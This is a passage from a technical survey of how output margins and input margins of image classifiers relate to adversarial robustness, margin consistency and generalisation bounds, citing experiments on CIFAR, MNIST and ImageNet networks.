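| Input margin | 1.7 | 1.0 |

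The output margin doubles, which lengthens the interval in directions where the slope stays the same. In the sensitive direction, the slope grows faster than the output margin, so both the interval and the input margin shrink.

*Neural Expansion* offers a similar explanation for the MNIST network. Its lower bound on the interval is proportional to the output margin, less an allowance for curvature, divided by the direction's singular value. The paper suggests that training raises the output margin, lowers the small singular values and may raise the large ones, but notes that nobody has proved this. Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian norm falls, which *Neural Expansion* tries to reconcile with growth in the large singular values by arguing that the many small values outweigh the few large ones. This is doubtful, because the norm depends on the sum of the squared singular values,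 which the largest values dominate. A likelier reason for the fall is that Novak and colleagues measured the slope of the probabilities, which softmax flattens as confidence grows.

The shrinking intervals are consistent with the fall in input margin that Mickisch and colleagues observed, but they don't prove that it fell in this network, because the nearest boundary point may lie between the singular directions. For example, the decision boundary is at least as far away in network B as in network A along any single coordinate, yet a small movement in thousands of coordinates at once changes B's prediction.

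Other measurements in *Neural Expansion* suggest why a network can be accurate despite a small input margin. The loss gradient, which attacks follow, often had 80–95% of its cumulative projection in the five directions to which the network is most sensitive. The difference between two natural images typically had only 20–40% of its projection there. Ordinary variation between images therefore falls mostly in directions to which the network is less sensitive.

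Whether the minimum or the average interval better measures local simplicity depends on what "simple" means. If it means that the prediction stays constant throughout a ball, the input margin is the right measure by definition, and one short direction limits the ball however long the average interval is. If it means that the function depends on only a few directions, the full set of intervals is more informative. A linear function that uses one of its 784 inputs is very simple in this sense, even at a point where its input margin is almost zero. By that standard, the MNIST network may have become simpler around its images even if the nearest boundary moved closer. The average interval is only a rough guide, because it does not show how the interval lengths are distributed or whether the logits bend inside the region where the prediction stays the same.

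## Whether the two margins rank examples in the same order

A network's output margins can grow during training while its input margins shrink, so changes in one do not reliably predict changes in the other. Once the network is trained, the output margin might still show which images lie closest to the decision boundary. This would save the computation needed to attack every image.

### Margin consistency

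Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if both margins put all inputs in the same order. For any inputs x₁ and x₂,

d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) exactly when m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂).

An input is fragile at a threshold ε if its input margin is at most ε. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every finite set of inputs and every ε, there is a threshold λ such that the fragile inputs in the set are exactly those whose output margin m(x) is at most λ.

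The proof starts with a margin-consistent network, where λ is set to the output margin of the fragile input with the largest input margin. Because both margins rank inputs in the same order, an input is fragile exactly when its output margin is at most λ. If the network is not margin-consistent, some input A has a smaller input margin than another input B but an equal or larger output margin. When ε equals A's input margin, A is fragile and B is not, but any λ high enough to flag A also flags B.

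The two margins can rank examples in different orders. In the earlier example of rank correlation, image A has an output margin of 8 and an input margin of 1.6, B has 5 and 0.4, and C has 3 and 0.9, so B ranks above C by output margin but below it by input margin.

| ε | Fragile images | Values of λ that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | Below 3 |
| 0.5 | B | None |
| 1 | B and C | From 5 to just below 8 |
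| 2 | A, B and C | 8 or more |

At ε = 0.5, λ must be at least 5 to flag B, but any such λ also flags C. Because of this one discordant pair, the output margin cannot separate the images for any ε from 0.4 to just below 0.9. At other values of ε it separates them perfectly, even though the Kendall correlation is only 0.33.

### Results for adversarially trained networks

Ngnawé and colleagues measured the Kendall correlation between the two margins in 19 CIFAR-10 and 13 CIFAR-100 networks, all adversarially trained. They took most from RobustBench, a public collection of networks built to resist adversarial changes, and trained five themselves. For each network, they used FAB to estimate the ℓ∞ input margins of all 10,000 test images, without limiting the size of the change.

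To check these estimates, they measured the share of images that were correctly classified and had an input margin above 8/255, a common limit for changes to CIFAR images. This share should equal the network's accuracy under attacks of that size. It differed from the accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. The check supports the estimates around 8/255 but provides little evidence about the estimates for images much farther from the boundary.

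The correlations were high in all but two networks. One was trained with the method from *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), and the other with a 2023 method by Xu and colleagues. An appendix adds ten CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist ℓ2 changes and five ImageNet networks, which were tested on 1,000 images.

The table also shows how well the output margin detects fragile images. AUROC is the chance that a random fragile image has a smaller output margin than a random robust one, so guessing gives 50%. The last column gives the share of robust images wrongly flagged when λ is high enough to catch 95% of the fragile ones.

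| Networks | ε | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93–98% | 13–33% |
| 13 on CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94–98% | 12–30% |
| 10 on CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 96–99% | 6–22% |
| 5 on ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 91–96% | 25–36% |
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 0.43 | 83% | 83% |
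| Ding and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 0.28 | 67% | 83% |

Ngnawé and colleagues mention a maximum correlation of 0.86. A correlation of 0.75 means that the two margins rank 87.5% of all pairs of images in the same order. The AUROC is usually higher, around 95%, because it counts only pairs on opposite sides of the threshold, whose input margins tend to differ more. The output margin works better as a first filter than as a final test because it raises false alarms. It also gives no guarantee for any single image.

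The same output margin can correspond to very different distances in different networks. The output-margin threshold λ needed to catch 95% of fragile images ranged from 1.20 to 11.04 across the CIFAR-10 networks, so setting it requires attacking some images in each network. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random images to set λ, then estimated accuracy under attack as the share of test images that were correctly classified with an output margin above λ. The estimates were close for the networks with high correlations and poor for the two exceptions.

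More robust networks were not more margin-consistent. Of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, the one from Xu and colleagues had the third-highest accuracy under attack but the second-lowest correlation between the two margins.

### What the ordering requires

The Lipschitz bound does not guarantee the same order, because it only limits how large the output margin can be at a given distance from the boundary. The order depends on how slopes vary between images. Let s(x) = m(x)/d(x), the average slope over the distance to the nearest boundary point. If the function is linear that far out and the runner-up class has the nearest boundary, s(x) is the gradient norm. For two images with m(x₁) > m(x₂), the input margins have the same order exactly when

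s(x₁)/s(x₂) < m(x₁)/m(x₂).

The two margins can therefore rank a pair of images in the same order even if the slopes differ. But if the image with the larger output margin also has the steeper slope, the slopes must differ by a smaller factor than the output margins. In the example, B has a slope of 12.5 and C has a slope of 3.3. B's slope is 3.75 times C's, but its output margin is only 1.67 times as large, so the two margins rank B and C in opposite orders.

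A simple model shows how much variation is compatible with the measured correlations. Suppose that log m and log s are independent and normally distributed across images, with standard deviations σₘ and σₛ. The Kendall correlation between the two margins is then

τ = (2/π) · arctan(σₘ/σₛ).

A correlation of 0.85 requires σₛ to be about a quarter of σₘ, 0.75 requires about two fifths, and 0.28 requires about twice σₘ. Real slopes and output margins may not be independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

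Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) provide some evidence in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* that gradient norms measure these slopes well in adversarially trained networks. They used the one-step estimate to predict the share of images that would survive an attack. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and changes of 8/255, the prediction was 55.0% and the measured accuracy was about 56%. The estimate was much less accurate for an adversarially trained MNIST network and changes of 0.3, with a prediction of 56.7% and a measured accuracy of 95%.

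Ngnawé and colleagues hypothesize that a network is margin-consistent if the layers before the last one multiply distances by the same factor for every image, at least perpendicular to the boundary. Because the last layer is linear, the distance to a boundary in the last inner layer's activations is a logit difference divided by the norm of the difference between two classes' weights. These norms are similar enough that using the exact distance instead of the output margin changed no correlation by more than 0.04. Whether the two margins rank examples in the same order therefore depends mainly on the earlier layers.

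To test this hypothesis, they measured how far the activations move between each image and its nearest adversarial version. This distance correlated with both margins, as predicted. The result does not explain why adversarial training would make the layers scale distances so evenly.

*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large output margin at a point where its local Lipschitz constant is also arbitrarily large. The example has logits A − nt and 0, where t is the distance moved in one direction. With A = 10 and n = 1,000, the output margin is 10 but the boundary is only 0.01 away. However, the slope is the same everywhere, so the classifier is perfectly margin-consistent, and the theorem gives no reason against using output margins to rank inputs within a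 network.

### The two exceptions and the pseudo-margin

Both exceptions came from methods that enlarge input margins directly. Standard adversarial training allows the same size of change for every image. Ding and colleagues instead set the size of the change for each image to its current input margin, and minimise the loss at the nearest boundary point. Xu and colleagues used FAB to find such points during training.

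Ngnawé and colleagues don't explain why these two networks differ from the rest. Unequal weights in the last layer are not the main cause, because when they used the exact distance in the last inner layer, the correlations rose only from 0.28 to 0.32 and from 0.43 to 0.45.

One possible explanation is that standard adversarial training links the two margins by changing every image by the same fixed size. The loss is low only if the correct class keeps a large lead after that change. If the loss instead applies at each image's own boundary point, where the output margin is close to zero, no common distance ties an output margin to an input margin. Nobody has tested this explanation, and one result complicates it. An ℓ2 network that apparently used Ding and colleagues' method had a correlation of 0.66, the lowest of the ten ℓ2 networks but far above 0.28.

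For these two networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict a pseudo-margin, a score meant to rank images by input margin:

1. They estimated the input margins of 5,000 random training images and set 1,000 of these images aside for validation.
2. They gave the activations of the classifier's last inner layer to a fully connected network with five layers of 512 units.
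3. They trained this network to minimise the squared difference between its output and the estimated input margin.

At test time, the pseudo-margin needs no attack, only one run of the classifier and the small network.

| Network | Score | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Output margin | 0.28 | 67% | 83% |
| Ding and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88% | 51% |
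| Xu and colleagues | Output margin | 0.43 | 83% | 83% |
| Xu and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 94% | 33% |

The activations therefore contain information about the input margin that the output margin lacks. Even so, both pseudo-margins ranked images less accurately than the plain output margin did in any of the other 30 CIFAR networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes.

### Ordinarily trained networks

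Ngnawé and colleagues tested only adversarially trained networks. They argue that input margins may not be meaningful in networks that misclassify every image under attack, because all the images are then close to the boundary. These margins can still differ between images, so ranking the images by input margin could give the same order as ranking them by output margin.

*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango et al., 2021) compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. In the adversarially trained networks, which had 41.5% accuracy under attack, a large output margin was a strong sign that an image would still be classified correctly when attacked. The ordinary networks had 0% accuracy under attack, so output margin could not predict which images would survive. Smaller attacks would be needed to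 show whether images with larger output margins took larger perturbations to misclassify in those networks.

Ordinary and adversarially trained networks also ranked images differently by confidence. For 11.8% of images, the rank within the image's class differed by more than half the maximum possible. Two adversarially trained networks differed this much on only about 1.1% of images. An image's rank in an ordinary network therefore doesn't reliably predict its rank in an adversarially trained one.

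Carlini and colleagues found a link between confidence and input margin in networks trained without adversarial training. On ImageNet, input margin correlated most strongly with confidence and with agreement between networks. On the three smaller datasets, it correlated most strongly with how little the output changed after further training. They suggest that confidence is less informative on MNIST because networks give most images a probability of at least 0.999. They averaged confidence over several networks, so these results don't directly show margin consistency within one network.

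*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measures how far the logits of 48 convolutional networks and 36 transformers move when the input changes. In the convolutional networks, this movement had a rank correlation of −0.02 with the output margin. The paper concludes that the images whose predictions change are mostly those with small output margins. This fits the condition on slopes, although a correlation near zero would not be enough if the movement varied much more between images than the output margin did. The experiment also counts the predictions that change under given perturbations, rather than finding the smallest change that alters each prediction.

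There is no direct evidence that ordinary networks are as margin-consistent as adversarially trained ones. Baldock and colleagues used ordinary networks in their experiments on prediction depth, so the high correlations in robust networks don't show that the output margins in those experiments ranked images by their true distance to the decision boundary.

When comparing different networks, the one with the larger output margin can have the smaller input margin. Adversarial training usually increases input margins, but Shafahi and colleagues found that it reduced the gap between logits. It reduced the gradient of that gap much more, so the ratio of the gap to its gradient increased. For example, if the output margin falls from 20 to 5 while its gradient falls from 200 to 10, the input margin rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

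### Recent uses of the relation

Several recent methods rely on small output margins to find fragile examples. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, reduce the cost of adversarial training by attacking only some of the images in each batch, with a preference for those with small output margins. Asante and colleagues compared this with choosing images at random and with their own score, which divides the change in the logits by the change in the pixels when an image is flipped, cropped or otherwise altered without changing its label. The table gives the accuracy under attack, in per cent:

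| Images attacked in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.86 | 36.09 | 14.21 | 8.81 |
| 20%, at random | 91.82 | 31.95 | 10.22 | 8.79 |
| 20%, by small output margin | 91.60 | 31.92 | 12.83 | 5.85 |
| 20%, by change in logits | 93.52 | 38.49 | 18.27 | 12.90 |

Choosing images by output margin beat random choice only on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with the results on margin consistency, because those concern finished networks, and the most fragile images may not be the most useful to train on. The score based on changes in the logits roughly estimates the slope, so it is not an input margin, which is the output margin divided by the slope. Asante and colleagues did not test a score that combines the output margin and the slope.

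In *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, Khazem (2026) trains networks to have larger output margins and lower sensitivity to input changes. One term in the loss penalises output margins below 1, and another penalises changes in the predicted probabilities after mild noise or blur. The ratio of output margin to average sensitivity increased, and accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 39.9% to 43.5%. Khazem points out that stability under sampled noise does not guarantee a small worst-case slope, so the result does not establish that input margins grew.

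The term "margin-consistent" is also used in medical imaging, with a different meaning. Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation for a classifier of lung tissue slides. These correlations are between the network's inner features and its logits, so they don't show that output margins rank slides by their distance to the decision boundary in input space.

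*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses output margins to detect images that someone has already altered, which does not require margin consistency. If an alteration of size at most ε changed the prediction, the original image lies within ε of the altered one and has a different predicted class. The altered image's input margin is therefore at most ε, and by the Lipschitz bound its output margin is at most Lε. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, that output margin is at most 1.

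This limit is useful only if L is small. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) found that ordinary CIFAR networks were highly confident in wrong predictions caused by attacks, while adversarially trained networks were less confident in their errors. So in an ordinary network, an attacked image can have a large output margin even though the original image, which the network classifies differently, is very close to it.

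## Output margins as predictors of generalisation

The output margin can help to rank images within one network by their distance to the decision boundary, but researchers have used it for longer to compare whole networks. Since the 1990s, learning theorists have proved that classifiers with large output margins on their training data, relative to the size of their weights, should make few errors on new data.

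### Why a large margin should help

A classifier that fits its training data may still fail on new data, and the risk grows with the number of functions that training could have chosen from. With N possible functions and n training examples, there is a 99% chance that no function's test error exceeds its training error by more than

√((ln N + ln 100)/(2n)).

A large margin lets us replace the classifier with one from a smaller set. If the output margin is at least γ at every training example, changing each logit by less than γ/2 doesn't change any training prediction, so we can round the weights as long as the logits stay within that limit. For a network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each and 50,000 training examples, the formula gives a generalisation gap of at most 33 percentage points. If the margins are large enough to round each weight to 4 bits, the bound falls to 17 points.

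The rounded network might still disagree with the original on new inputs, so proofs replace the count of errors with a ramp loss. Let m be the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit. The ramp loss is 1 if m is zero or less, 0 if m is at least γ, and 1 − m/γ in between. Changing every logit by at most ε changes m by at most 2ε, and the loss by at most 2ε/γ. A larger γ therefore allows a coarser set of functions to approximate all the networks to a given accuracy in the loss.

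### The spectrally normalised bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky turned this argument into a bound for deep networks in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

test error ≤ low-margin share + Õ( ‖X‖·R·ln W/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ).

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The other parts are:

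- **Low-margin share:** the fraction of training examples with m at most γ. Raising γ increases this share but shrinks the complexity term, ‖X‖·R·ln W/(γn).
- **‖X‖:** the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs. For inputs of length r, ‖X‖/n is r/√n, so more data lowers the bound if R/γ stays the same.
- **W:** the largest number of units in any layer, counting the input. Only its logarithm matters.
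- **R:** the spectral complexity of the network.
- **√(ln(1/δ)/n):** an allowance for an unlucky training set.

For a ReLU network, let sᵢ be the spectral norm of layer i, and let bᵢ be the sum, over the layer's units, of the lengths of their incoming weight vectors. Then

R = (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_L) · (Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2).

The theorem also allows bᵢ to measure the distance from fixed reference weights, such as the identity for a residual network.

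The bound limits the test error of the whole network, but its value is usually too large to be informative. In a network with ten layers of 500 units, where each layer has a spectral norm of 2 and each unit has incoming weights of length 1, the product of the spectral norms is 1,024 and R is about 8 million. With 50,000 inputs of length 30 and γ = 10, the complexity term is about 100,000 even without its constants and logarithms, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, describe almost all existing bounds as vacuous in this way for current deep learning tasks.

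The product is so large because it is calculated as if every layer stretched its input as much as it can. A bound that covers all networks with a given product cannot avoid this. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the complexity of this class, measured by how well it can fit random labels, grows at least in proportion to the product. The bound may still rank networks correctly, and most experiments test whether it does.

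### What normalisation cancels

Take a network with two inputs, hidden units ReLU(3x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and logits equal to the two hidden units. At the input (1, 1) the logits are 3 and 1.

| Change to the weights | Output margin | R | Output margin divided by R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 14.0 | 0.142 |
| Second layer times 10 | 20 | 140 | 0.142 |
| Second hidden unit's incoming weight times 9, outgoing weight divided by 9 | 2 | 31.1 | 0.064 |

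Multiplying a whole layer by ten multiplies both the output margin and R by ten, so their ratio stays the same. Rescaling a single hidden unit leaves the function unchanged but more than halves the ratio. This normalised output margin therefore depends on how the weights represent the function as well as on the function itself.

### Distributions of normalised margins

Bartlett and colleagues tested their measure by training AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, once with true labels and once with random ones, using plain stochastic gradient descent with no regularisation. The raw output margins of the two networks had similar distributions, although only the network trained on true labels generalised to new images. After they divided each margin by R‖X‖/n, the network trained on random labels had clearly smaller margins.

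During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but the product divided by the margin did not. Comparisons between datasets were weaker evidence that normalised margins predict generalisation. The margins were much larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, as expected, but about as small on CIFAR-100 with true labels as on CIFAR-10 with random labels.

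Random labels are also an extreme test. Jiang and colleagues point out that they change the dataset artificially, so a measure that detects them may not distinguish ordinary networks. In *Distribution of Classification Margins*, Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021) kept the labels fixed and trained 100 convolutional networks to tell cars from birds in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The networks shared the same five-layer architecture and hyperparameters (training settings), but the standard deviation of their starting weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.05, which led to different test errors.

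For each network, they divided the output margins by the product of the layers' norms and sorted them from smallest to largest. The area under the resulting curve is proportional to the average normalised margin. The AUM used to find wrong labels averages over epochs instead of images. When they put the 100 networks into ten groups of ten, the groups with larger areas had lower average test error. Networks with many images within 0.01 of their smallest margin had higher test error on average.

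This is better evidence than the comparison with random labels, but it has a similar weakness. Only the starting weights varied, and large starting weights could raise the test error and the product of norms independently of each other. Averaging over groups of ten also hides how often the measure ranks two individual networks wrongly.

### Large comparisons of networks

Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven hyperparameters with three values each. They stopped training when the cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01, and summarised each network's output margins by their 10th percentile over the training set. If large margins help generalisation, the inverse of this percentile should be larger when the generalisation gap is larger. The table gives its Kendall rank correlations with the gap, for all the networks and for networks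 that differ in only one hyperparameter.

| What varied | Inverse output margin | Spectral bound |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.76 | −0.91 |
| Batch size | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Learning rate | 0.23 | −0.67 |
| Optimiser | 0.22 | −0.13 |
| Width | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Weight decay | −0.21 | −0.07 |
| Dropout | −0.59 | −0.76 |
| Everything | 0.12 | −0.54 |

A correlation of 0.12 means that the raw output margin ranked only 56% of pairs correctly. It ranked them well when depth varied but badly when dropout varied. More dropout, which switches off random units during training, usually reduced the generalisation gap but also tended to reduce the output margins.

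The spectral bound ranked networks in the wrong order more often than not for every hyperparameter. Deeper networks generalised better in this experiment, but each extra layer adds a factor to the product of spectral norms. Normalising by the weights therefore made the output margin a worse predictor here, although this normalisation had been essential for detecting random labels.

The stopping rule makes this a hard test for raw margins. With two classes, a loss of 0.01 on a single example corresponds to an output margin of about 4.6, so networks with the same average loss can't differ much in their typical margins. But without such a rule, a measure could succeed just by reflecting how long each network had trained.

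Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that a measure's average performance hides the cases where it fails. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one hyperparameter, such as a depth of two blocks versus three, and trained ten networks for each setting. They then checked whether each measure predicted which setting generalised better, ignoring differences small enough to be noise. Each of the 24 measures, including the inverse output margin and several norms divided by the margin, gave the wrong prediction every time for at least one pair of settings. The spectral measures also did poorly on average.

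This standard is strict, because a measure fails if it gets even one of many pairs wrong. But a theory that explains generalisation by large margins should at least not predict the wrong direction of change in generalisation when someone adds a layer.

### Changing the optimiser or the learning rate

Zhang and Louis (2025, revised 2026) make the strongest recent criticism in *Position*. They argue that many measures are fragile, because small changes to training that barely affect test error can change a measure's size or reverse its trend.

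Their main example is the path norm. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds in an input of all ones, adds up the logits and takes the square root. They also divide by the square root of the number of training examples. Unlike R, the path norm does not change when a single hidden unit is rescaled, which makes it one of the more promising ways to normalise a margin. In the small network above, the path norm divided by the output margin is √10/2, or about 1.58, in all three rows of the table.

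Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate:

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent with momentum | 0.01 | Starts near 10⁵ and falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | Near 0.1, moving both down and up |
| Adam | 0.001 | Starts at 10⁵ to 10⁶ and falls by four orders of magnitude |

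Dividing by the output margin didn't remove these differences. With momentum, for example, the divided curve was about ten times lower but had the same shape. Test error fell similarly in all three cases.

The trend with harder data also depended on the settings. As the share of wrong labels in a training set of 10,000 images grew, the path norm moved in opposite directions at Adam learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001. Someone who saw only one of these graphs could conclude that harder data lead to larger norms or to smaller ones, depending on the graph.

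The measures also kept changing after the network had fitted every training image. At a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm divided by the margin drifted down with momentum and up with Adam. Zhang and Louis suggest that the logits keep growing after the classifications have stopped changing, and that Adam amplifies this drift while momentum restrains it.

Growing logits can't be the whole explanation. If the logits grow because the last layer's weights grow, the path norm and the output margin grow by the same factor and their ratio stays the same, as in the small network. An appendix reports that, for the same architecture, dataset and learning rate, the inverse output margin fell quickly and then levelled off with both optimisers. Steadily growing logits would have kept lowering it.

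Another of their experiments suggests a different source. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size and so cancel the scale of the weights before them. Zhang and Louis prove that, if a network's output doesn't depend on the scale of its weights, a suitable schedule of rising learning rates produces the same function at every step as ordinary training, but with ever larger weights. If the weights grow by 0.05% per step relative to those from ordinary training, they are about 148 times as large after 10,000 steps. When Zhang and Louis trained a fully connected network on MNIST in this way, the path norm rose by many orders of magnitude, whether or not it was divided by the margin, while test error hardly changed.

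This case is the strongest evidence against the idea that normalised margins measure simplicity, because two networks that compute the same function cannot differ in how much that function varies or bends. A measure that separates two networks with the same test error is not necessarily wrong, since those networks could still differ in how simple they are.

### How unstable each measure is

Zhang and Louis also computed an instability score for each measure, defined as the median difference in the measure's logarithm between pairs of training runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. The runs covered two datasets, three architectures, seven learning rates and two optimisers. The table gives the median score over the six combinations of dataset and architecture.

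| Measure | Median difference in logarithm | Typical factor between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0 | 1 |
| Inverse output margin | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| Path norm divided by margin | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| Path norm | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| Product of spectral norms divided by margin | 65.3 | About 10²⁸ |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | About 10²⁸ |

The product of spectral norms is so unstable because differences between runs multiply across layers. If the norms in two runs differ by a factor of 3 in each of 50 layers, the products differ by a factor of about 10²⁴. The margin varies by a factor of only about 1.2, so dividing by it makes almost no difference, and ranking networks this deep by the normalised margin is practically the same as ranking them by the product of spectral norms.

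The raw output margin is one of the more stable measures, but it isn't perfectly stable. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam, the inverse margin fell smoothly as the training set grew when the learning rate was 0.001. When the learning rate was 0.01, it stopped falling partway, although accuracy showed no similar stall. Some of the margin's stability comes from the stopping rule, which ended every run at either 100% training accuracy or a loss of 0.01. A stable measure can also be uninformative. The number of parameters, for example, is perfectly stable but is the same for any two networks with the same architecture.

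### The alternative bound

Zhang and Louis favour a bound that ignores the trained weights. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights classifies all n training examples correctly. For two classes, the test error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) < (ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ₁) + ln(1/δ₂))/(n − 1),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the permitted chances of an unlucky training set and an unlucky function. If P is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, n is 10,000 and both chances are 1%, the error is below 9.7%. The bound is low when the architecture readily produces functions that fit the data, which is a form of simplicity relative to the architecture.

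On MNIST with a ResNet-50, this bound was 10.1%, while test errors were between 1.4% and 2.5%. The path norm in the same runs ranged from 0.02 to 2,980, depending on the optimiser and stopping rule. Shuffling the pixels of the training and test images independently, which destroys the useful information, raised the bound to 50.4% and the test error to about 45%.

The bound depends only on the architecture and the data, so it can't explain why one optimiser generalises better than another. It applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, not to a particular trained network. To estimate P, researchers also approximate the network by an infinitely wide one, which leaves out how real networks learn new features. Zhang and Louis acknowledge these limits and use the bound as a reference for testing other measures.

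### Whole networks and single inputs

All these results concern whole networks, and rest on the claim that a network with large output margins relative to its weights is simple overall, because a coarser function could replace it. Baldock and colleagues claimed instead that the function is simpler near images with larger margins. The spectral bound does not support this, because it divides every image's margin by the same R, which leaves the images in the same order. A single image also hardly affects the bound. Among 50,000 training images, one with a margin below γ adds 0.002 percentage points to the share of images below γ, however the function behaves around it.

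In a small experiment, Bartlett and colleagues added random noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins and to images with large margins. The predicted label changed for 5.86% of the small-margin images and 0.04% of the large-margin ones. This supports a link between the output margin and local simplicity, in the sense that predictions near high-margin images rarely change under random noise. It doesn't show that the nearest boundary is farther from those images.

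An image's margin also depends partly on the training run. Once a network had fitted CIFAR-10, Banburski and colleagues gradually discarded all but the 200 training images with the smallest margins without reducing the network's test accuracy. But these images were not consistently the same across runs. A small margin in a single network is therefore weak evidence that the image is hard.

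## Input margins as predictors of generalisation

In experiments, the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary has predicted generalisation poorly, although input margins should predict it better than output margins because they need no normalisation when all the networks compared share a dataset. Distances predict it much better when researchers measure them inside the network, or at the input but only along the directions in which the training images vary most.

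### Distances at several layers

For *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, researchers at Google trained 756 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tried to predict each network's generalisation gap:

1. They computed the one-step distance to the boundary for each correctly classified training image, at the input and at three evenly spaced hidden layers.
2. They normalised each layer's distances, dividing them by the square root of the layer's total variance.
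3. They summarised each layer's distances by five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and the ends of the range without outliers.
4. They fitted a linear regression to the logarithms of the resulting 20 numbers θ₁ to θ₂₀:

predicted gap = b + a₁ log θ₁ + … + a₂₀ log θ₂₀.

The table gives the share of the variation in the gap that different regressions accounted for, adjusted for the number of features.

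| Features | Convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | ResNets, CIFAR-10 | ResNets, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four layers | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| All four layers, not normalised | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Best single layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Spectrally normalised output margins | 0.73 | – | – |
| Input margins estimated from the Jacobian | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

The full regression also worked on networks it had not been fitted to, with scores of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96. Some of the variation was easy to predict, though, because some of the convolutional networks were trained with 20% wrong labels.

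A high score also doesn't mean that larger margins go with better generalisation at every layer, since the regression can give a layer negative weight. For example, a network with 85.1% test accuracy had larger hidden margins than one with 55.2%, but slightly smaller input margins. Mouton later fitted similar regressions to the networks of the PGDL competition. Hidden margins accounted for 63% to 93% of the variation in six of the eight tasks. Input margins scored between −0.25 and 0.51 in six tasks. A negative score means that the regression's predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

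If large margins caused good generalisation, training for larger margins should improve test accuracy. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues tried this in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018), using a loss function that enlarges the one-step distances at the input and at hidden layers. According to Mouton and colleagues, the margins grew measurably but test accuracy did not improve significantly. However, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues cite earlier work by Sokolić and colleagues in which maximising an approximate input margin did improve generalisation.

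### The PGDL benchmark

Fitting a regression requires networks whose generalisation gaps are already known. The PGDL competition set a harder problem (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). Participants submitted code that takes one trained network and its training data and returns a number, which should be larger for networks with larger gaps. All the networks were trained until they fitted their data almost perfectly, and the final ranking used four tasks that the participants had not seen.

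The organisers wanted to avoid rewarding a measure that merely reflects one hyperparameter, so they scored entries by conditional mutual information. For each pair of networks, let G be their order by generalisation gap and M their order by the submitted measure. The mutual information I(G; M) is the amount by which knowing M reduces the uncertainty about G. The organisers compute it within groups of networks that share the same values of a set S of hyperparameters, average over the groups, and take the worst case:

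score = the smallest value of I(G; M | S)/H(G | S) over the possible sets S,

where H is the uncertainty about G without M. Suppose deeper networks generalise better and a measure simply counts layers. It is informative when S is empty, but among networks of equal depth it is constant, so its score is zero.

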